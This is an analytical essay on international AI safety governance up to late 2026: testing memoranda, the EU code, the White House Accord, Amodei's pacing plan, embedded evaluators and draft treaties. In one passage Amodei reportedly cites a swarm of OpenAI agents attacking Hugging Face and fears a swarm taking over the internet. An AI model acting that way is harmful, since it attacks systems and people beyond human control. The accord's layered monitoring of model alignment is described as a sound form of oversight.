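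In August 2024 the American institute separately signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). The institute nevertheless planned to work with its British counterpart on recommendations to the two companies (Nextgov, 2024, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*).

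Britain had access to an Anthropic model before either Britain or the United States had a memorandum with the company. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the Americans.

The European Union instead published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which any company that offers such a model in Europe can sign. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which applies whether or not it signs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

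| Date | Agreement | Companies | How they joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley access pledge | Eight | Common pledge |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen at first | Common text, others joined later |
| August 2024 | US testing memoranda | Anthropic, OpenAI | Separately |
| February to December 2025 | UK memoranda | Anthropic, then OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Separately |
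| July to August 2025 | EU code of practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others | Open to any provider |
| October 2025 | Memorandum with Japan's institute | Anthropic | Separately |
| April 2026 | Australian memorandum | Anthropic | Separately |
| May 2026 | US testing agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Separately |
| June 2026 | Singaporean memorandum | Microsoft | Separately |
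| September 2026 | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Common text |

Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, signed testing memoranda with the US government before they signed with Britain. Google DeepMind signed with Britain first, but it is an odd case because it has an American owner and a London headquarters. Neither government is known to have objected to the order.

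Companies have mostly accepted general duties in shared texts and negotiated access to their models privately, and the American agreements of May 2026 suggest why. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A company would want to settle who may see such a model, and where, before signing. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities, so a company that signs early may have to renegotiate when the government changes.

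### What Australia and Anthropic signed

The Australian government published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic. After an opening statement of shared aims, the memorandum has nine clauses on what the two sides "intend" to do. Only clause 2.1 is mainly about model safety. It lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, to promote a shared understanding of capabilities and risks.

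Anthropic described the same agreement in stronger terms.

| Subject | Signed text | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information | Technical exchanges | The company will share its findings on capabilities and risks |
| Joint evaluation | "Collaborations", without a mention of tests | It will take part in joint safety and security evaluations |
| Access before release | Not mentioned | It mentions early access in other countries but does not expressly promise it to Australia |
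| Economic data | Use of Anthropic's data on AI adoption in four sectors | It will share the data with the government |
| Investment | Larger presence to be explored, data centres to meet government expectations | It is exploring data centres and energy projects and preparing a Sydney office |
| Legal force | None | No claim of any |

Anthropic says the arrangement mirrors those it has with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. If so, Australia can expect considerably more than clause 2.1 provides. But the company could do much less than it announced and still comply with the text it signed.

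The firmest wording concerns other subjects. Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with what the government expects of data centres (clause 3.3) and "will promote" workers' skills (clause 5.2). The economic data come from the company's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, and cover natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Other clauses deal with energy supply, start-ups and the use of AI in the public service.

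Under the closing paragraphs of its memorandum with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Anthropic gets no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulation, and the government can make similar arrangements with other companies. Australia therefore remains formally free to choose its next partner. Neither Washington nor Beijing is on record as objecting to the memorandum.

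### Safety cooperation and market entry

Clause 1.3 explicitly links good conduct to business. Anthropic is committed to upholding Australian laws and values "so as to maintain strong social licence for investment". On the day it announced the memorandum, Anthropic also announced 3 million Australian dollars in Claude credits, divided among four research institutions. The credits will support rare disease research and computing education. They also bring in new users and probably cost Anthropic less than their face value.

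Both sides can gain from the memorandum. Australia's new institute needed people who knew how frontier models behave. Anthropic gets early contact with the officials who may one day regulate it, and a role in planning the power supply its data centres would need. But a minister hoping for a data centre may be reluctant to publicise a bad test result. No such case is publicly known in Australia, but the memorandum does not require the institute to publish anything.

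Microsoft's memorandum with Singapore looks less commercial, since the reported terms include no data centres, economic data or credits. The company signed it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the two announced it on 12 June 2026. The Independent Singapore reports that they plan to study AI agents, develop benchmarks, test safety in several languages, and exchange research findings and operational experience.

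Microsoft still has a commercial interest in one part of the agreement. The two sides will explore how governments and operators of critical infrastructure can use frontier models responsibly, and they expect to produce a white paper on what these users need and what responsibilities providers should bear. Microsoft wants these users as customers, and it will help define its own responsibilities towards them. A regulator can learn a lot from that exchange but would be wise to ask Microsoft's competitors too.

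A memorandum does not seem to determine whether a government gets access to the most sensitive models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws. By early June 2026, the American government and the British institute had access, and Anthropic had offered it to the EU after talks. Twelve named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 unnamed organisations could also use it. OpenAI had decided to give its own cyber model to the European Commission.

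Chatham House describes the rest of the world as excluded. Australia is not on the list, two months after signing its memorandum, although some of the unnamed organisations could be Australian. Britain could offer a capable testing team, and it published an evaluation of Mythos in April. The EU could offer a very large market, where it had a law to enforce. Either asset may be worth more to a company than a general promise to cooperate. A middle power might do better to build its institute before negotiating with companies. Singapore seems to have come closer to this than Australia did, since its institute had led joint tests before Microsoft signed.

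### Washington's first look at new models

Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to let the American government examine their most capable models early. Under the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process has three stages:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
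2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select the partners who get the model early, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing models and said that such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

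The companies' objections helped shape the order. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, says the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the delay to Trump's worry that the policy could weaken America's technological advantage. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

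The order places the 30 days before release to other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The difference could matter for allies. If a developer gives the US government a finished model on 1 September and treats Britain's institute as one of the later partners, the institute could start testing on 1 October. Under the May draft it might have waited until 30 November, and under the 14-day version it could have started on 15 September. A country outside the trusted group would have to wait for the public release, however short the first stage was.

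The order does not mention foreign institutes. It neither prevents a developer from giving Britain a model on the same day as the NSA nor requires the government to count allies as trusted partners. No public record shows an American official objecting to an allied institute's early access. NIST's May 2026 announcement mentions evaluators from across the American government but no foreign institute, whereas the 2024 agreements came with plans to involve the British. The omission may reflect the new administration's priorities, or the announcement may just be shorter.

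The closest thing to a documented objection is the export-control directive of the same month, which barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Washington evidently did not exempt its allies' citizens, although the directive was not aimed at allied testing. Any government that signs with an American developer therefore also depends on the US government, which is not a party to the agreement. Emily Darlington, a British Labour MP with a background in technology, made the same point in September. The National quotes her as saying that Britain will not get access to things "they don't want us to have".

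### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it had made a testing agreement with CAISI in May and would join the Paris Call in November.

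The companies accepted four layers of control.

- **Monitoring**: each company watches its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intended.
- **An internal team** checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
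- **An external auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
- **A committee of independent directors** receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not set up a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Each company can hire a different evaluator who applies different tests, which would make the results hard to compare. The companies promised to meet regularly to work out standards, so comparability may improve.

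The June order offered the American government a first look at models, but the accord gives no government, American or foreign, a role in checking them. An allied institute that wants to know what an auditor found would still have to ask the company or hope that the auditor publishes its findings.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had published a plan for slowing AI development seventeen days before he signed the accord. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change of pace: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

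1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

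Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said that the steps did not have to happen strictly in order, but the first makes the second easier. A company that agrees to slow down will want to know whether its competitors are doing the same, and resident evaluators could tell it. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also urged companies to set voluntary standards alongside legislation, because passing laws takes time.

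Events soon departed from that order. On 25 September, the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel, although American companies had no common limit on their pace. Amodei welcomed the channel, which belongs to the third step, but it deals with accidents and does not slow anyone down.

Other company leaders partly supported Amodei's proposal. Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, reports that Trump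 rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. China had a reason to be suspicious, since Amodei also wanted to restrict its access to advanced chips.

### Whether one company can go first

Anthropic has shown that a company can take the first step alone. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them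 without revealing the redacted material.

That last provision ties the company's hands in Fearon's sense, because Anthropic would damage its reputation if it abused its right to redact. Otherwise, the step is a fairly small burden. Evaluators take up staff time and could leak secrets, but they do not delay Anthropic's model releases. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. Anthropic's example is therefore little evidence of whether any company would take the second step alone.

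The evaluators' independence is also incomplete. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies still choose who reviews them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, and Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other developers could leak the architecture. Other partners have less independence. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it can publish.

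Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company. Banks get teams of examiners who follow long-established procedures, and he says six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models improve. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, which is a strong reason for a government to take over the arrangement eventually.

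Amodei's critics also suspect his motives. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and Alberto mentions readers who saw the essay as marketing for it. An agreed limit on progress would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. Competition authorities would have similar concerns about rivals who agreed to hold back their products, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Even if Anthropic is acting out of self-interest, the public would still benefit from the first step if METR found a serious fault and published it.

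Anthropic's unilateral promises have a mixed record. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Other leading developers adopted their own policies, and every signatory to the Seoul commitments later agreed to something similar. This is the best evidence that one company can lead others to follow. But in the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current one contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. Evaluators with the right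 to publish their findings would at least make such a change harder to overlook.

Amodei calls it a "race to the top" when companies copy one another's good practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this happens: recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best current safety practices are inadequate, and notes that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

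By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. His outline would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic says it has begun to follow these principles voluntarily. A company can adopt the first three measures even if its competitors do not, but limiting self-improvement and slowing down put it at a disadvantage unless the law also binds those competitors. An American law would not bind the ones in China.

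## Draft treaties that specify who signs first

Only an international agreement could bind Chinese developers as well as American ones. Researchers and company leaders have proposed several such agreements but disagree about who should sign first: the United States and China together, a group of middle powers, the United States and its allies, or any state that accepts a common threshold for dangerous models.

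### The United States and China first

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would stop the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades.

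An executive council governs the agreement. Its initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto. The council can amend the text without the consent of the other parties, who can only send it recommendations. Scher and colleagues want few states to hold a veto so that the rules can keep up with the technology. But smaller states would lack the kind of influence that Mexico and Sweden had over the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

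The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. The ban would cover models well behind the current frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Verification centres on chips. Each party has 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Parties track new chips from the factory onwards. They also restrict research into better algorithms, because it has cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year.

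A gap in the rules for surprise inspections lets either founder block an inspection of its own territory. Any party can request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the council has to approve it by consensus. The procedure is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely more on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would receive everything that the agreement's technical body learns.

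They also sketch a gradual route to the full agreement, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. Washington and Beijing would begin with a joint declaration, including a pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would set up secure lines, make confidential yearly disclosures and warn each other of large training runs. Other countries could copy the disclosures' format. After testing verification on each other, the two powers would lead negotiations on the binding limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September resembles part of the second stage, although they have skipped the pledge.

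MIRI's draft treaty would attract other states by offering access to supervised computing power and technical help for poorer countries. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and could not buy AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recognises a right, if sanctions fail, to carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence.

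The plan works only if both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear losing the race, if dangerous training continues to need large numbers of traceable chips, and if nearly all other states follow the two leaders. Scher and colleagues concede that the first condition did not hold in mid-2025, and it still looks far off. The two governments' clearest shared rule on military AI covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the plan would require them to let each other's inspectors veto training runs in their most valuable data centres. Scher and colleagues respond that leaders who became alarmed would need a text ready to negotiate from. A milder plan from July 2026 also depends on both powers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

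### Middle powers first

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI risk, have proposed a binding agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Their argument begins with what they call the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power that cannot build superintelligence or stop others from building it may ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins.

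*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists four conditions for an ally's bet on its patron to succeed. The patron has to develop superintelligence first, keep it under control and avoid an extremely destructive war with its rival. It then has to respect its ally's sovereignty, although nobody could force it to. Suppose the patron has a 60% chance of winning the race, and each of the other three conditions has an 80% chance of holding if the previous ones did. The bet then has about a 31% chance of succeeding.

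Those odds are poor, but the wager could still be the best choice if resisting both superpowers is even less likely to work. Alliance also brings benefits long before superintelligence arrives. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its capital and energy to obtain concessions from Washington. The United States wants Emirati investment now, but might not need it if it had superintelligence.

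Under the proposed agreement, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of non-members' AI services. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research cross a red line and what penalty follows. Penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would impose each penalty together to spread any retaliation among them. They could adopt verification rules like those in MIRI's draft.

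None of this would begin until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The population requirement is much harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30% of world output at market exchange rates but only about 9% of the world's people. Adding India would be enough, as would adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. But India signed neither of the middle-power declarations of autumn 2026, and Indonesia and Brazil have joined China's AI organisation.

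The agreement also assumes that its members can hurt a superpower more than it hopes to gain by winning the AI race. Its proponents accept that this may stop being true, because a government that believes superintelligence is close might tolerate even complete isolation for a while. The coalition therefore has to form early, before most governments are likely to see it as urgent.

Keeping the members together would be even harder. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the plan an all-in strategy that gives members no way to back out and great rewards for defecting. A superpower could offer chips and market access to the first member that broke the embargo. The activation threshold makes joining safer but doesn't reduce the temptation to defect afterwards.

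### A coalition led by Washington first

At a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reportedly proposed an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, relayed this from a CNBC report based on two anonymous people with knowledge of the discussions. Sam Altman called for an international testing forum instead. The lunch produced no binding commitments. Constantin writes in the headline that Canada "said yes", but Canada is not known to have signed anything on the subject.

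Neither man is known to have published a text for the coalition, so its members, rules and inspections remain unspecified. Amodei had described a similar coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it, democracies secure the chip supply chain, advance quickly and deny chips to their adversaries. They use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that support them, until their adversaries are better off accepting the same bargain. Scher and colleagues class this as a plan to race ahead while slowing opponents.

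In his September 2026 essay, Amodei put more weight on restraint. Companies in democracies would agree on limits before their governments approached authoritarian states. Neither essay is a reliable record of what he proposed at lunch. Hassabis has suggested in interviews that AI needs bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither resembles an American-led coalition, because CERN's members are nearly all European and do not include the United States, while the IAEA's include China.

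The coalition would need a lasting American lead and a US government willing to use that lead for safety. Pax Silica shows that the Trump administration can recruit allies quickly, but the administration recruited them to protect supply chains. The plan could also provoke the race it is supposed to manage, because if Beijing expects the coalition to use AI for military superiority, it has strong reason to speed up and to distrust a later invitation. Amodei could answer that China is already racing, and that a coalition with the best chips at least has something to offer.

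### A treaty that applies to dangerous models

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a treaty whose main obligations depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Above a threshold, auditors would check the model and the developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues summarise the treaty without naming first signatories or penalties for states that stay out.

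The thresholds in the reviewed proposals run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the leading companies passed the top of that range years ago. With any of these thresholds, the treaty would apply to American and Chinese frontier developers from the day their governments joined. Only countries further behind would have time before the obligations applied to their developers.

Computation also has to be a reasonable guide to danger, and auditors have to be able to recognise an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult. They quote the British institute as saying that tests cannot currently certify that a system is safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology but be unable to help a novice make a weapon.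 An institute that ordered an expensive pause on such evidence would face a furious developer and probably a sceptical government. Other researchers would make developers prove that their models are safe, but developers would then face the same difficulty.

The institutes would also need powers they are far from having. Their current network agrees on methods, and the United States has stopped taking part in its joint tests. Congress would have to let an international body halt an American company's work.

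| | Great powers first | Middle powers first | US-led coalition first | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | United States and China | States with 20% of world output and 20% of population | United States and allies, no list published | None named in the summary |
| Trigger for widening | Inducements and pressure from both powers | Rising cost of staying out | None reported | None in the summary, a compute threshold triggers the duties |
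| Verification | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence agencies | Could adopt MIRI's rules | None reported | Audits by a network of institutes |
| States that stay out | No chips, then sanctions, force as a last resort | Trade restrictions, rising to isolation, self-defence in extreme cases | None reported | No penalty in the summary |

### Whether middle powers can steer American development

Leicht thinks that middle powers cannot steer frontier AI development in the United States, and that safety advocates should stop asking them to try. Advocates hoped to influence American developers through European law, which formally sets conditions for selling a model in Europe. A company that cannot afford to build a separate European version has to change how it develops the model for everyone. Leicht argues that this works best when few politicians are paying attention, because companies can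 then adapt to the rules before opposition forms. The EU's data protection law may have succeeded in this way.

AI is now too prominent for that. The American government watches who regulates its companies, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht expects developers to enlist the American government to get around any rule that becomes a real burden, and he doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more welcoming of such rules. He has even less hope for the United Nations, which he says has no real power over an issue when a major country objects. He thinks no American government would let another country dictate what it does about AI, because defending national control is strategically important and an easy way to win votes.

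He also thinks the attempt does harm. It lets American opponents dismiss safety measures as "European-style". Advocates who announce that a treaty is meant to constrain the United States make it harder to agree on any treaty that would have constrained it as a side effect. At home, they ask overstretched governments to use their limited leverage on a global mission, and then lose credibility on questions of national interest.

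Leicht would rather have them prepare middle powers for AI built elsewhere. Criminals may attack rich countries whose governments have been slow to build defences. If American AI companies replace local workers, income that a middle power used to tax will move abroad, whereas the United States could tax those companies and redistribute the money. He also worries that countries under such strain could start conflicts that make the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous for everyone.

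The best reply begins with the supply chain for AI chips, much of which lies outside the United States. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors, two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the memory, and the Netherlands has ASML. Leicht concedes that such countries have "real leverage", although he thinks using it would be economically suicidal. They could probably delay American development but not stop it, because chips already in data centres would keep running and the United States would have a strong reason to build its own factories. A threat to cut off supplies therefore weakens over time, and carrying it out would make it weaken faster.

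Large markets offer a less drastic form of influence. Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice, and Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after talks. This suggests that companies still make some concessions to keep European customers, which counts against the broadest version of Leicht's argument. But the EU obtained access and disclosure, not slower development, and Leicht would probably say that the companies gave up little.

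American attitudes have also changed more than he expected. In late 2026 the Trump administration agreed to talk to China about AI safety, and Amodei asked for a law to slow frontier AI development. However, there is no public evidence that middle powers caused either change.

Some writers want middle powers to build up their strength first. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends investing in factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which powerful AI would need, and advises against trying to match American frontier models. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues for partnerships among countries with complementary strengths. Leicht accepts that middle powers in a stronger position might one day influence development. He disagrees with Conjecture and ControlAI partly about order, because he wants middle powers to build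 strength before bargaining, while they fear that superintelligence will arrive first. Leicht's case is convincing against a plan to halt American development, but much less so against asking for test results, early access or incident reports.

### If China refuses for two years

Suppose that all four agreements open for signature in January 2027 and that China stays out until January 2029.

MIRI's draft treaty would hardly function without China. It has no article on entry into force, so the United States and its allies could try to begin alone. But they could not start any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, because a Chinese inspector has to approve each one. They would first have to rewrite the articles on the council and on training. The rewritten agreement would still commit them to a presumption against selling China AI chips or the machines that make them. If China trained a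 model above the limit, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre. The draft does not require such attacks, and few governments would risk one against a nuclear power.

American developers would meanwhile have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. If that is still right, China would be ahead for the remaining eighteen months. Its algorithms would also improve. At the past rate, a given level of ability would need only a ninth as much computation after two years. Sixteen H100s, which need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, could then train an equally capable model in about 81 days. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a halt has to include China, so Washington would probably limit itself to preparations such as tracking chips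 and developing inspection methods.

The middle-power agreement does not need China's signature. Its obligations would begin only once enough states had joined to reach the 20% thresholds. Members would then immediately have to restrict AI trade with China, and with the United States if it also stayed out. If Chinese developers crossed the agreed red lines, members would impose sanctions, then embargoes. Their strongest measure, cutting off ASML's equipment, would affect China less than the United States because ASML already cannot sell its most advanced machines to China. Pressure on both countries could therefore slow the United States more. China could also retaliate by withholding refined minerals.

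The proposal from the G7 lunch has no text, so a Chinese refusal would not trigger any obligation. Under the strategy in Amodei's 2024 essay, the coalition would expect China to stay out at first, and would keep restricting its access to chips and recruiting other countries. His 2026 plan would let democracies agree on limits among themselves while they looked for an agreement with Beijing that they could verify. They could probably slow down only as much as their lead allowed.

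As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, the conditional treaty would continue to bind its members. Institutes would audit large models in member countries and could pause them, but would have no authority over Chinese developers. They could test the models that Chinese companies publish for download, but only once anyone could use them. If the United States had joined, every pause would put its companies further behind China, and the institutes would come under heavy pressure never to order one.

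The drafts also differ in the terms China would face if it joined late. MIRI's draft reserves a council seat for China by name, so China would gain a veto as soon as it joined, and two years of refusal would have lost it little influence. If the middle powers had started without China, it would face red lines and penalties that others had written. That gives Beijing a reason to join the middle powers' coalition early if it expects the coalition to succeed, and to ignore it otherwise.
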